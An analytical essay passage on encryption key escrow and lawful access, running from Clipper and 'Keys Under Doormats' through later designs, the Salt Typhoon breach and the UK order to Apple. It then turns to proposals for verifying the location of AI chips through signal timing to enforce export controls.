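In a simple scheme for escrowing messages, the sender's software encrypts each session key a second time, under a custodian's public key, and sends this extra copy with the message. This resembles the data recovery centres of the 1990s.

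By 2015 companies were moving away from encrypting session keys under long-term public keys, because anyone who stole the matching secret key could decrypt everything ever sent with it. They were adopting forward secrecy, in which devices delete each session key after use and long-term keys serve only to authenticate the devices.

Suppose a spy has recorded a company's traffic for three years and then steals the long-term key from its server. The company discovers the theft and replaces the key ten days later. Without forward secrecy, the spy can read all three years of traffic. Forward secrecy limits the spy to traffic from those ten days, which the spy can read only by actively interfering in each exchange as it happens.

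As in 1997, Abelson and colleagues objected that a custodian's key must still work after the users have deleted theirs. They concluded that all known methods of third-party escrow are incompatible with forward secrecy. The objection mattered more in 2015 because Google, Twitter and Microsoft were already using forward secrecy and would have had to give it up. A thief could get messages from as far back as the police need access, so a requirement for a year's access would put a year's messages at risk.

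Escrow can also undermine a recipient's confidence that a message is genuine. Many services use authenticated encryption, in which one temporary key both hides a message and lets the recipient check that nobody has altered it. A third party who gets the key can forge messages as well as read them. Anderson and Roe warned in 1997 about escrowing signature keys, but in authenticated encryption the same key protects both secrecy and authenticity. Designers could go back to using separate keys, though Abelson and colleagues say this would double the computing work and create many opportunities for mistakes. The danger is greatest during the live exchanges that wiretaps are meant to intercept, because a forger can still deceive the recipient.

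### Complexity

Clipper's access mechanism was in a single family of chips that one agency had designed. A mandate in 2015 would have required hundreds of thousands of developers around the world to add the mechanism to many different pieces of software. New features can interact unexpectedly with old ones, and the access mechanism would have been harder to test because police would have used it secretly.

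Abelson and colleagues give several examples of how easily complex software goes wrong. The Heartbleed bug came from a missing check in OpenSSL, which about two-thirds of websites used for encryption. It went unnoticed for two years and left 17% of websites vulnerable to data theft. Researchers took 17 years to find a flaw in a well-known method, published in 1978, for two computers to identify each other. Neither flaw had anything to do with government access, which shows that encryption is difficult to get right even without it.

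The export controls of the 1990s provide more direct evidence. They led to web software that included deliberately weak encryption, and some of it was still in use in 2015 because website operators did not want to lose even the few per cent of customers who had old software. As a result, researchers were still finding vulnerabilities caused by the export rules 15 years after the government relaxed them.

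### Speed, split keys and offline storage

Anyone who holds the keys to millions of people's messages is an obvious target. Abelson and colleagues cite the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, on which many federal agencies relied. They also cite a 2011 theft from the security company RSA, a closer parallel to key escrow. The thieves took the "seed keys" from which RSA's login devices generated other keys, so a break-in at one company weakened the security of its customers.

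Security engineers normally protect such valuable keys by splitting them among several people or keeping them offline. Abelson and colleagues argue that the police's demand for rapid access would make it "impractical to store keys offline or split keys among multiple keyholders". This is their most important claim for anyone considering split custody, but they make it in a single sentence, and they do not say how rapid the access would have to be or give an example of a split system that was too slow.

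Clipper's first release procedure kept the key halves split and offline. To meet the two-hour target, the government planned to give up offline storage but keep two custodians. Clipper therefore supports the claim about offline storage better than the claim about splitting. Split keys can still be released quickly, because two computers in different agencies can each answer a request in seconds.

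However, speed reduces the protection that splitting provides. If both custodians answer automatically, nobody has time to notice that a request looks odd. If they also run the same software, one flaw may expose both shares.

*Warning Signs* (Weitzner, 2016) gave a fuller argument on behalf of the same authors. Software companies have experience protecting the valuable keys they use to sign updates, but they use those keys perhaps a dozen times a year, and one company controls each key. Police and intelligence agencies in many countries would probably need an exceptional access key several times a day, and even three times a day is about 90 times as often. The closest existing example was the keys that banks use to link customers' PINs to their accounts. Banks keep these keys in tamper-resistant hardware and use them only in restricted, automated and audited ways, yet security failures still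 happen regularly.

Figures from one prosecutor suggest that several requests a day was a cautious estimate. In *Going Dark* (2015), the transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee's July hearing, Manhattan district attorney Cyrus Vance reports that his office had tried to examine 92 devices running iOS 8 over about six months and that 74 of them were locked. That is nearly three locked devices a week for one office, and Vance was speaking for prosecutors in some 3,000 counties.

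Two custodians who hold separate keys may not be independent. When a technologist proposed requiring one key from the police and another from the phone's manufacturer, Weitzner replied that a phone from a Chinese manufacturer would have only one layer of protection against Chinese intelligence. He was assuming that the Chinese government could obtain the manufacturer's key. Clipper had a similar weakness because the President had authority over both custodians.

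The argument about speed is strongest for live wiretaps and emergencies. Police can usually wait to unlock a phone they already hold, so they could send it to the manufacturer, which could keep its keys offline. Abelson and colleagues considered this option and objected only that the manufacturer would have to protect the keys for a long time. An inspector who wants last month's workload records could often wait too, but a regulator trying to stop a shipment of smuggled chips might need access sooner.

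### Jurisdiction

Abelson and colleagues thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. If the United States could require access, other countries could too, and they would not all have independent courts. A British developer with users in China might have to decide whether to give the Chinese police access. Someone would have to hold the keys for messages between the United States and China, and the two governments would have to agree on whether either could obtain a key without the other's consent.

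Criminals could also easily evade the rules by buying a phone or downloading an application in a country that did not require escrow. To prevent this, a government might have to block foreign software or ban its use. Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity researcher at Stanford, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that officials might even have to inspect phones at the border for unapproved applications.

At the hearing, Senator Orrin Hatch asked whether other governments would demand the same access. Comey replied that it would be great for the Chinese people if China accepted the American requirements of probable cause and a neutral judge. Sally Yates, the deputy attorney general, said that companies already decide how to operate under repressive governments. These answers describe how access should work in the United States but do not explain how a company could refuse a foreign government. A company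 can resist a demand more easily when it cannot comply than when it merely declines, as Weitzner argued about Apple, which makes iPhones in China and sells many there.

### Communications data and stored data

"Keys Under Doormats" is mostly about the contents of messages, but records of AI chips have more in common with what it calls communications data, which traditionally meant records of who called whom and where mobile phones had been. Telephone companies keep these records for their own purposes, and police use them in most investigations of serious violent crime. The companies can already read the data, so police need a subpoena but not an escrowed key.

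For this kind of data, Abelson and colleagues are mainly concerned with which country's police can demand it. Police outside the United States complained that they had to ask American companies for data they had once obtained at home. "Keys Under Doormats" also warns that an internet user's location is hard to determine, and that users can cheat by using foreign software or routing their traffic through another country. A chip's location is often what the regulator wants to know, and timing a signal gives better evidence of it than an internet address does.

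"Keys Under Doormats" also says that its analysis covers systems that give police direct access to readable data, such as automated searches of a social network. Its example is the list of surveillance targets at Google. This warning applies to chip registries more directly than the arguments about forward secrecy do. Officials need to read a registry's old entries, so nobody would plan to make those entries permanently unreadable. An intruder who gets into the officials' system can read them without a key.

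"Keys Under Doormats" makes its main concession on stored data, or "data at rest". Many companies already escrow the keys to their employees' laptops. If investigators want to read the laptop of a rogue trader in London, a police officer can serve a notice on the bank's chief executive, and the bank can unlock it. Abelson and colleagues accept that this "works tolerably well" within a company, or in a fairly well-regulated industry in one country.

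This arrangement still has gaps. The trader may have used other encryption software, failed to deposit the key properly, or forgotten a password. The custodian may be in another country or on the opposite side of a lawsuit. The main objection in "Keys Under Doormats" is that the arrangement does not scale across different technologies and legal systems.

An iPhone of the time allowed one passcode guess every 80 milliseconds, so trying every six-character code of lower-case letters and digits would take about five and a half years. To give police a faster way in, the manufacturer would need another key that could unlock the phone. It would also have to recognise thousands of police agencies around the world and check that each one lawfully held the phone it wanted to unlock. A bank that deals with one set of employees and one national police force has a much easier task.

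AI chips fall between these two situations. A few companies design the most advanced ones, and many owners are large businesses that a regulator can identify, as with banks. But the chips cross borders, and the owners who matter most for export enforcement are those who want to hide. A bank also has its own reasons to keep an employee's key, whereas a chip owner may gain nothing from depositing records for a regulator.

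### Questions for any proposal

The report ends with 25 numbered points, nearly all of them questions that the authors wanted governments to answer before drafting a law. They are in four groups:

- Scope and freedoms: which systems the law covers, whether users may add their own encryption, how countries resolve conflicting rules, and how the design allows secret surveillance of a few suspects without also allowing secret surveillance of everyone. One question asks about data that machines send to each other, such as readings from industrial equipment, which is the closest the list comes to chip telemetry.
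- Planning and design: the expected costs and benefits, how engineers would test prototypes, what would happen to existing products, which governments and companies would help with the design, and whether outsiders could review the technical details.
- Deployment and operation: who would enforce the rules and certify products, who would set global standards, and who would be liable if a flaw exposed everyone's data. The authors ask what would happen "when (not if)" somebody revealed the secret keys.
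- Evaluation: who would measure the system's effectiveness, cost and abuse, what would cause the government to end it, and whether companies would respond by encrypting less.

Clipper's designers had answered some of the questions in "Keys Under Doormats". They had named the custodians, published a release procedure and estimated the running costs. They had no good answer on liability, and they kept the cipher secret. A custodian of chip records could use much of the list unchanged, especially the questions about liability and about when the system should end. But the report does not say what answers would be adequate, so a government could answer every question and still not know whether its proposal was safe enough.

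### Comey's position and the missing design

Comey told the Senate Judiciary Committee that encryption protected innovation, health care and his own children. But he was concerned that recruiters for the Islamic State found followers on Twitter and then moved them to encrypted applications, where the FBI could not read their messages even with a court order. He accepted that a solution might be impossible, but thought that nobody had given the problem "an honest, hard look".

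In his 2014 speech, Comey had said that the FBI wanted to use the "front door", with clear legal rules. By July 2015, Yates was telling senators that the government wanted companies to remain able to read their customers' data, so that they could hand it over when a court ordered them to, and that it did not want a door at all. The companies would hold the keys, whereas in the 1990s the government had planned to hold them. In their joint statement, Yates and Comey said that no "one-size-fits-all" strategy would work and that the administration had not decided whether to seek legislation.

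This left the details of custody to the companies. Comey told the senators, "I do not come with a solution." When Senator David Perdue later asked him about using a single key or a split key, Comey answered that people should not look to the director of the FBI for innovation, and did not say which he preferred.

Neither side could measure the problem well. Yates had no count of the investigations that encryption had blocked, because investigators did not apply for wiretaps they knew would be useless. Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised two presidents on privacy, cited official reports that showed a dozen cases a year or fewer, though those figures were too low if Yates was right. Swire argued that police had gained far more from location data, text messages and records of people's contacts than they had lost to encryption. In *Thoughts on Encryption and Going Dark*, Landau (2015)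 also disputed the idea that widespread end-to-end encryption would leave investigators in the dark. Abelson and colleagues recalled a failed FBI prediction from 1992 that no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible within three years. That failure is a reason to be cautious about later warnings, but locked phones were a real obstacle for Vance's office.

*Keys Under Doormats* does not analyse a concrete design, which is a reasonable objection to it. The authors chose the scenarios themselves, so they could not show that every possible system would fail, yet their summary calls the governments' proposals "unworkable in practice". They answered that nobody had given them a design to analyse, and that Comey's speech was the closest thing to a statement of requirements they could find. They asked officials to publish detailed specifications, and advised legislators to reject any return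 to the policies of the 1990s until officials did so.

Lin told the senators much the same thing, but was less certain how the analysis would turn out. He said that neither side could prove its case without a specific design, and that the government should supply one because it wanted the access. He suspected that officials were avoiding this because any design would attract enormous criticism. He pointed out that the government had at least proposed a mechanism in the 1990s.

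Lin suggested estimating how long an attacker would need to defeat a particular design. Thirty seconds would clearly be too short, and 1,000 years would probably be long enough. Engineers make similar estimates for nuclear reactors by working out the probability of each sequence of failures that could lead to a meltdown. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power use different numbers, but they can see where they disagree. Lin was not sure the method would work for computer security and called it a research problem.

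"Keys Under Doormats" was right that governments should have proposed a design first, but the lack of one limits what the report's arguments can establish. The argument that access conflicts with forward secrecy is the most general, because the conflict follows from the requirement to read old messages. The arguments about complexity and speed depend on how many companies a system covers and how quickly it has to respond. By May 2016, technologists outside government had begun to propose designs that made those details easier to examine.

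## 2016–2026: newer designs for limited access and the disputes over them

The designs that appeared after 2015 were specific enough for critics to analyse, and most offered less access than governments had asked for. Several covered only locked phones that police already held. In early 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock a phone used by an attacker in San Bernardino, California, but the case ended without a ruling when the FBI found another way to unlock it. Access to seized phones is also easier to secure than access to live messages, because someone who steals an access key needs the phone as well.

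### Clear

The best-known proposal came from Ray Ozzie, formerly a top engineer at Microsoft, who called it Clear. Steven Levy's 2018 *Wired* article, which Columbia Engineering carries on its website, tells how Ozzie presented it to an invited group at Columbia University. Clear would work like this:

1. The phone's vendor, such as Apple, generates a public key and a matching secret key. It puts the public key in every phone and keeps the secret key in a vault.
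2. Each phone encrypts its own passcode under the public key and stores the result.
3. Police with a warrant and the phone in hand make it display the encrypted passcode, which they send to the vendor.
4. The vendor checks the request, decrypts the passcode and sends it back.
5. When the police use the passcode, the phone permanently freezes, so that nobody can alter its contents or use it again.

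This removes much of the danger of remote mass surveillance. Someone with both halves of a Clipper key could have decrypted years of recorded calls, but a thief with Clear's secret key would still have to take each phone from its owner. Requiring the phone itself serves the same purpose as a second custodian, and this safeguard is more independent of the vendor than NIST was of the Treasury. Freezing the phone also makes it hard to search it secretly and give it back.

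The vendor's key would still work on every phone the vendor had sold, and the vendor's staff would have to tell real warrants from forged ones. An owner could also defeat the scheme by installing an app that encrypts the data a second time.

At the Columbia meeting, the cryptographer Eran Tromer found a flaw in Ozzie's proposal that arose under certain circumstances. Ozzie felt that the proposal had started to change the debate, but Bellovin, who was in the room, wrote in *Ray Ozzie's Proposal* (2018) that one could draw the opposite conclusion. One flaw does not doom a design, but Tromer found this one in a single meeting after Ozzie, an experienced engineer, had worked on the problem for about two years.

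Others objected to the attention Clear received. Pfefferkorn (2018), in *Ray Ozzie’s Key-Escrow Proposal Does Not Solve the Encryption Debate*, complained that Levy's article gave critics three paragraphs out of nearly 5,000 words. A Cato Institute commentary found little in Clear that was fundamentally new.

### The argument from signing keys

Phone makers sign software updates with a secret key, and a thief who obtained it could make a malicious update look genuine to every phone. Rod Rosenstein, deputy US attorney general from 2017 to 2019, argued for what he called "responsible encryption" on the grounds that if companies can protect that key, they can presumably protect one more.

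The usual reply is that police would use an access key far more often than companies use signing keys, as Weitzner argued in 2016. Ars Technica's *Ray Ozzie’s crypto proposal* (2018), an op-ed by several cryptographers, adds that the system would have to authenticate thousands of police agencies. A company with a signing key has to authenticate only its own release team.

Design can partly control how often an access key is used. A vendor could keep the key in hardware that decrypts at most a fixed number of passcodes a day, which would limit the damage from a break-in. But people would still have to check whether a warrant from a county sheriff is genuine, and that work grows with the number of agencies.

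Misuse of a stolen signing key is also easier to detect than misuse of a stolen decryption key. A thief who misuses a signing key has to produce something, such as a fraudulent certificate or a malicious update, and researchers may find it. Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer point out in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* that a thief with a decryption key can read copied data without leaving a trace. This is a strong objection to escrowing the keys to messages, but it is weaker against Clear, because the thief would also need the phone itself and the owner would notice it was missing.

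Pfefferkorn also doubted that such a system was needed. According to SecurityWeek's *The Argument Against a Mobile Device Backdoor for Government*, she argued that police could already get into devices by existing legal methods, and that criminals would keep using encryption the rules did not cover.

### Delay instead of a master key

In *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018), the computer scientist Stefan Savage proposed a design meant to work without the vendor's master key. The phone stores a copy of its owner's passcode in a component that the phone's software can write to but not read. To retrieve the passcode, police must hold the phone for an extended period and obtain an authorisation for that particular phone.

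No single stolen secret would therefore open all phones, which answers the objection that escrow concentrates risk. The delay also prevents quick, secret searches, whether by a corrupt officer or by a thief who has the phone for an hour. However, it means that investigators in a kidnapping might get the passcode too late. The design also relies on the component resisting physical attack, much as Clipper relied on its tamper-resistant chip.

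Green and colleagues accept that physical safeguards of this kind can reduce the risk of mass surveillance, but think they would be hard to extend to messaging or telephone software, since police cannot physically seize a message in transit.

### Making access expensive

Charles Wright and Mayank Varia proposed a design with no custodian. They compared it to a car's crumple zone, which gives way under a large enough force. Each message would have a key that someone with enough computing power could find by trial and error, at a cost chosen in advance. In their proposal, as reported by GCN (2018), an investigator would first have to spend between $100 million and several billion dollars solving a "gatekeeper" puzzle, and then between $1,000 and $1 million on each message. Varia suggested changing the puzzle every year or two.

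After the gatekeeper puzzle, the bill would grow like this:

| Messages read | At $1,000 each | At $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1 million |
| 100 | $100,000 | $100 million |
| 1 million | $1 billion | $1 trillion |

There is no escrowed key to steal and no official to bribe, and nobody can afford to read everything. The partial escrow schemes of the 1990s also made the government search for part of the key, but custodians held the rest.

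Access under this design depends on wealth rather than legal authority. Varia said that law enforcement and "nation-state organizations" should be able to solve the puzzles, and the latter include hostile intelligence services. A recorded message also gets cheaper to read as computers improve. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a message that cost $1,000 to read would cost about $31 after ten years, and a $100 million gatekeeper puzzle would cost about $3 million to solve.

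The price may be too high for ordinary police work even at the start. Fully investigating a suspect who had sent 5,000 messages would cost at least $5 million. Green and colleagues doubt that police would tolerate such costs, and add that the scheme does little to detect misuse. Wright himself said the key question was how to persuade technology companies to adopt the scheme, and he expected them to oppose a law requiring it.

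Wright and Varia's *A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata* applied the same method to stored records of network traffic, which resemble chip telemetry more than phone calls do. A company could set the price of access high enough to prevent bulk searches but low enough to permit particular investigations.

### Making access leave evidence

Clipper's release records stayed with the agencies involved, and the Justice Department would have audited its own investigators. Green and colleagues wanted decryption to require a public record. Kaptchuk explains in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* that the mathematics should make the master key unusable unless the warrant follows the agreed policy and an audit trail exists.

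Their first system covers messages sent after a warrant takes effect:

1. Police describe the messages they want, for example everything sent to one account, and ask a judge for a digital warrant.
2. If the judge approves, the police activate the warrant by posting an entry on a public ledger that nobody can erase. The entry proves that the warrant obeys limits fixed in advance, such as a maximum number of targets. It also contains whatever details the rules require the police to publish, and the warrant itself in encrypted form.
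3. Before sending a message, a user's software fetches the latest entry. It then encrypts the message once for the recipient and once for the police.
4. The police can open their copy only if the warrant covers that message.

The sender's software computes on the encrypted warrant, so it has no access to the names in the warrant. The police get *m* × θ, where *m* is the message and θ is 1 if the warrant covers the message and 0 if it does not. When θ is 0, the police copy reveals nothing about the message.

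An investigator could have satisfied both of Clipper's custodians with an invented docket number, but this design requires a judge's digital approval. If the judge were corrupt too, the entry would still appear on the ledger and the published limits would still apply. The ledger holds no decryption secrets for a thief to steal.

Green and colleagues promise that abuse of their system can be detected, but not that it will be prevented. Detection depends on someone watching the ledger who is able to act, and on entries that reveal enough to be judged without warning the suspect. The system also needs a trusted setup and phones that regularly go online, and it cannot stop criminals from encrypting their messages before they enter it. The researchers stress that they are testing whether such a system is feasible and do not propose it for use.

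Reading old messages is much harder because nobody knows, when a message is sent, whether a judge will later approve access to it. An ordinary solution would need a master key that could open everything, and a thief could use that key without being detected. Green and colleagues instead encrypt each message so that proof of an approved and published warrant serves as the key. This requires extractable witness encryption. Cryptographers can build related tools for some narrow kinds of statement, but a general version probably cannot exist.

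They also proved that anyone who built a system meeting their definition for old messages would also have built this kind of encryption for at least one related kind of statement. This does not prove that such a system is impossible, since that kind of statement might turn out to be an easy one. But it makes the 2015 forward secrecy objection more precise. Investigators who want to read messages sent before a crime are asking for the version that nobody knows how to make abuse-resistant.

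Simpler schemes provide part of the benefit. *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (2021) proposes a public log in which each entry can target only one device, so that anyone can count the devices under surveillance. A board with legal powers would check every entry against a genuine warrant. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) proposes requiring police to get approval from custodians and then physically find randomly chosen "delegates" before decrypting anything. This would make mass use laborious, and Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, who wrote the paper, did not expect police to prefer the scheme to ordinary escrow.

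Even a technically perfect system would not settle whether governments should have access at all. Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, warns that people who define privacy purely as security have little to say about such a system. Many of the objections in "Keys Under Doormats" were about security, and they would lose their force if the engineering succeeded.

### The studies of 2018 and 2019

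In February 2018 the US National Academies published *Decrypting the Encryption Debate*, which did not recommend for or against access. It offered eight questions to ask of any proposal:

- Would it give investigators access at the scale, speed and reliability they want?
- How would it affect the security of the data or devices concerned, and cybersecurity more widely?
- What would it do to the privacy, civil liberties and human rights of the people targeted?
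- How would it affect commerce, competitiveness and innovation?
- What would it cost, and who would pay?
- Is it consistent with existing law and other government priorities?
- How would other countries affect it, and how would it affect them?
- Could anyone evaluate and oversee it effectively over time?

These overlap with the questions at the end of "Keys Under Doormats", but they put usefulness to the police first, which the 2015 report had left to governments. They also have no passing threshold. Clear did poorly on them mainly because too many of its details were undecided. Without knowing how a vendor would staff its response centre or treat foreign requests, nobody could estimate how often the wrong people would gain access.

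A working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, went a little further in 2019. Its members included former security officials as well as Landau, who co-wrote the 2015 report. They recommended concentrating on phones in police custody, and thought that a method for opening one phone should not help open others. For data in motion, meaning messages and calls in transit, Green and colleagues quote the group as finding "no approach" that seemed reasonably promising. The group did not endorse any design for phones either.

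Two GCHQ officials, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, were more hopeful about access to messages. In 2018 they published six principles for such access, including transparency and no fundamental change in the trust between a company and its users. They suggested that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's conversation. The encryption would stay intact, and no custodian would hold a key.

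Landau (2018), in *Exceptional Access*, praised the principles but argued that the proposal did not meet them, because it worked only if the software misled users about who was in the conversation. She recalled that when the *Guardian* wrongly reported a backdoor in WhatsApp, journalists and human rights workers became worried, and some considered moving to less secure services. Experts could correct the story quickly because WhatsApp had published how its system worked, but they could hardly have reassured anyone about a system designed to hide listeners.

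Researchers disagreed even about whether to keep looking for a workable design. In *A Roadmap for Exceptional Access Research*, Varia (2018) called for more technical work on the problem, but Landau replied that Varia had not addressed the underlying security risks.

### Salt Typhoon

None of these designs became the normal way for police to get data. The wiretap systems in telephone networks remained in use, and in 2024 investigators found that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into US carriers. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that the group breached at least nine telecommunications and broadband providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The hackers targeted the phones of leading politicians, among them Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

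The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests.

The best-established fact about the wiretap systems is that the hackers copied court-ordered information. Accounts differ on how far they got into the systems themselves. The Congressional Research Service wrote, in a report summarised by the law firm blog Alston Privacy, that they "may have infiltrated" the system for court-approved access. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) says outright that they accessed carriers' systems for handling legal requests. Fortune reported in December 2024 that officials did not know the total number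 of victims or whether the hackers still had access to information.

The FBI and CISA did not say that the hackers set up their own wiretaps, as the intruders in Athens did. The hackers may not have needed to, since a list of surveillance targets is useful to a spy agency by itself, as in the earlier Google breach. The case therefore strongly supports the 2015 warning that lawful access systems attract foreign spies. It gives less support to the claim that those systems make the rest of a network easier to break into, because the joint statement does not show that the hackers got in through them.

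A June 2022 report commissioned by CISA had warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telephone networks, but CISA kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says Congress could have required better security in time if CISA had published it. That is uncertain, because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not entered through an old signalling weakness the report described. But the secrecy gave legislators less reason to act, and a government that oversees a custodian of sensitive data might similarly be tempted to hide the custodian's weaknesses.

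The agencies that request data can also be breached. On 17 February 2026 the FBI noticed unusual activity on a network holding surveillance data, including the results of orders to record whom a person calls. Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026) identifies the network as the Digital Collection System Network. By April the FBI had classed the breach as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), which says the bureau uses the network to manage wiretaps. Nextgov/FCW, in *FBI is probing ‘suspicious’ breach into bureau networks* (2026), could not confirm a link to wiretap systems. Splitting a key among custodians would not have protected this data, because the FBI had already received it.

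### The British order to Apple

Britain instead ordered Apple to remain able to read its customers' data. By default, Apple encrypts backups and photos in iCloud, its online storage service, but keeps the keys in its own data centres. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection (ADP) keep the keys for most of their data on their own devices, so Apple cannot read that data even under a court order. Apple still holds the keys for mail, contacts and calendars.

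In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the British government had given Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to maintain the ability to help investigators. Apple then withdrew ADP in Britain. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thinks the withdrawal was in effect how Apple complied. Britain had left Apple as the only custodian of keys that some customers would have preferred to hold themselves, without introducing a new form of escrow.

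The United States objected, which bears out the 2015 warning about conflicts between countries. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the notice to what one hears about China. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that Britain had withdrawn the notice and issued another aimed only at British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, then dismissed Apple's first challenge because circumstances had changed. In August 2026, the civil liberties group Liberty (2026) announced that Apple had filed a second challenge.

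Throughout this time the government refused to confirm that any notice existed. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, accepted that refusal in February 2026 in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). On 19 November, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected it in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). The tribunal stated that the government had given Apple a notice, and found that the government had not shown that confirming this would damage national security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, the judges thought that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice.

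The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal agreed that publishing them in full would be damaging. Outside experts therefore still cannot examine exactly what the government requires, although Abelson and colleagues asked governments in 2015 to allow such scrutiny. A government spokesperson said that Apple had helped police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". That is accurate for customers whose keys Apple already holds, but for customers with ADP, Apple would have to obtain keys it does not have. Apple says it will never build a backdoor or master key.

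As of late November 2026, new users in Britain cannot turn on ADP. Existing users will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple has set no deadline. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple disputes that the Act lets the government regulate the security features a company offers. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (anoni.net, 2026) points out that if the tribunal decides it does, it will be unclear whether any company operating in Britain can still offer a service in which only the users hold the keys.

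## 2023–2026: proposals to monitor AI chips and the Clipper comparison

The first detailed plans for monitoring AI chips went well beyond tracking. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network held in their memory. An inspector could retrieve the snapshots later, and the developer would have to prove which training run had produced them. Shavit also wanted governments to monitor the chip supply chain, because a developer with untracked chips could avoid the system. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, which considered chips that would stop working without a current licence.

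Congress first took up tracking, the part of these plans that export enforcement needed. On 15 May 2025, eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chip makers to include technology for verifying a chip's location before exporting it (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a matching bill in the Senate. One of the House sponsors was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed computer chips. Earlier that month, he had told Reuters about a plan that would also have prevented unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act's immediate requirement concerned only location, but disabling chips remained part of the debate.

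### Timing a signal

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so location verification near a border depends on very small delays. Suppose a cloud company says that a chip is in Hanoi, roughly 130 kilometres from the Chinese border. A landmark server in Hanoi sends the chip a challenge and receives the answer 0.6 milliseconds later. The signal averaged at most 0.3 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 0.3 × 300 = 90 kilometres away and must be in Vietnam.

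If the answer takes 1.2 milliseconds, the limit is 180 kilometres, and a circle of that radius includes part of southern China. That doesn't show that the chip was smuggled, because a chip nearly always looks farther away than it is. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, cables seldom run straight, and network equipment adds its own delay. The regulator could assume the speed of fibre, which would reduce the limit to 120 kilometres and place the chip in Vietnam. But a smuggler could then keep the chip just across the border and connect it by radio, which is faster than fibre. It is safer to assume the speed of light, repeat the test and keep the shortest delay.

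The server's challenge contains a random number that it has never used before, and the chip must sign that number with its secret key. If the chip signed only its name, the owner could record one answer in Hanoi, move the chip to China and leave an ordinary computer in Hanoi to replay the answer. But signing takes time, and each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. Designers can keep signing out of the measured time by timing a quick exchange that only the chip could complete and having the chip sign a record of it afterwards.

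Satellite positioning would be more precise than timing, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

Timing is also cheap. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million, and that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Clipper's escrow system would have cost a little more than that to run, but for far fewer devices. Spread over 100,000 AI chips, $12.5 million would be $125 per chip a year, and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. These estimates leave out the cost of investigating chips that fail the test.

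### How much smuggling there is, and how much tracking would catch

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. But he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

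The amount is much less certain. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, uses an estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Tavenner cites 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, which would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The two estimates may come from different models, so subtracting one from the other would not give a reliable figure for 2025.

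Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten chip smuggling schemes, but the true number may be higher. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's September 2026 report on chip tracking, told Tavenner that it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of the smuggling remains hidden. If the known schemes had moved 100,000 chips, for example, the total would be 200,000 in the first case and a million in the second.

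The CSET researchers judged methods of locating chips by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only signal timing and physical inspection met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software were too easy to cheat. The researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. A simulation can't show how real smugglers would respond, but a result this consistent probably doesn't depend on any single assumption. Inspectors would still be needed to follow up suspicious results.

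CSET concluded that timing would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. Its researchers did not expect it to stop smuggling, and warned that its shortcomings had received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays some of these:

- The method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, so it cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres.
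- It cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet would not cause any check to fail.
- An adversary with enough resources could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not.

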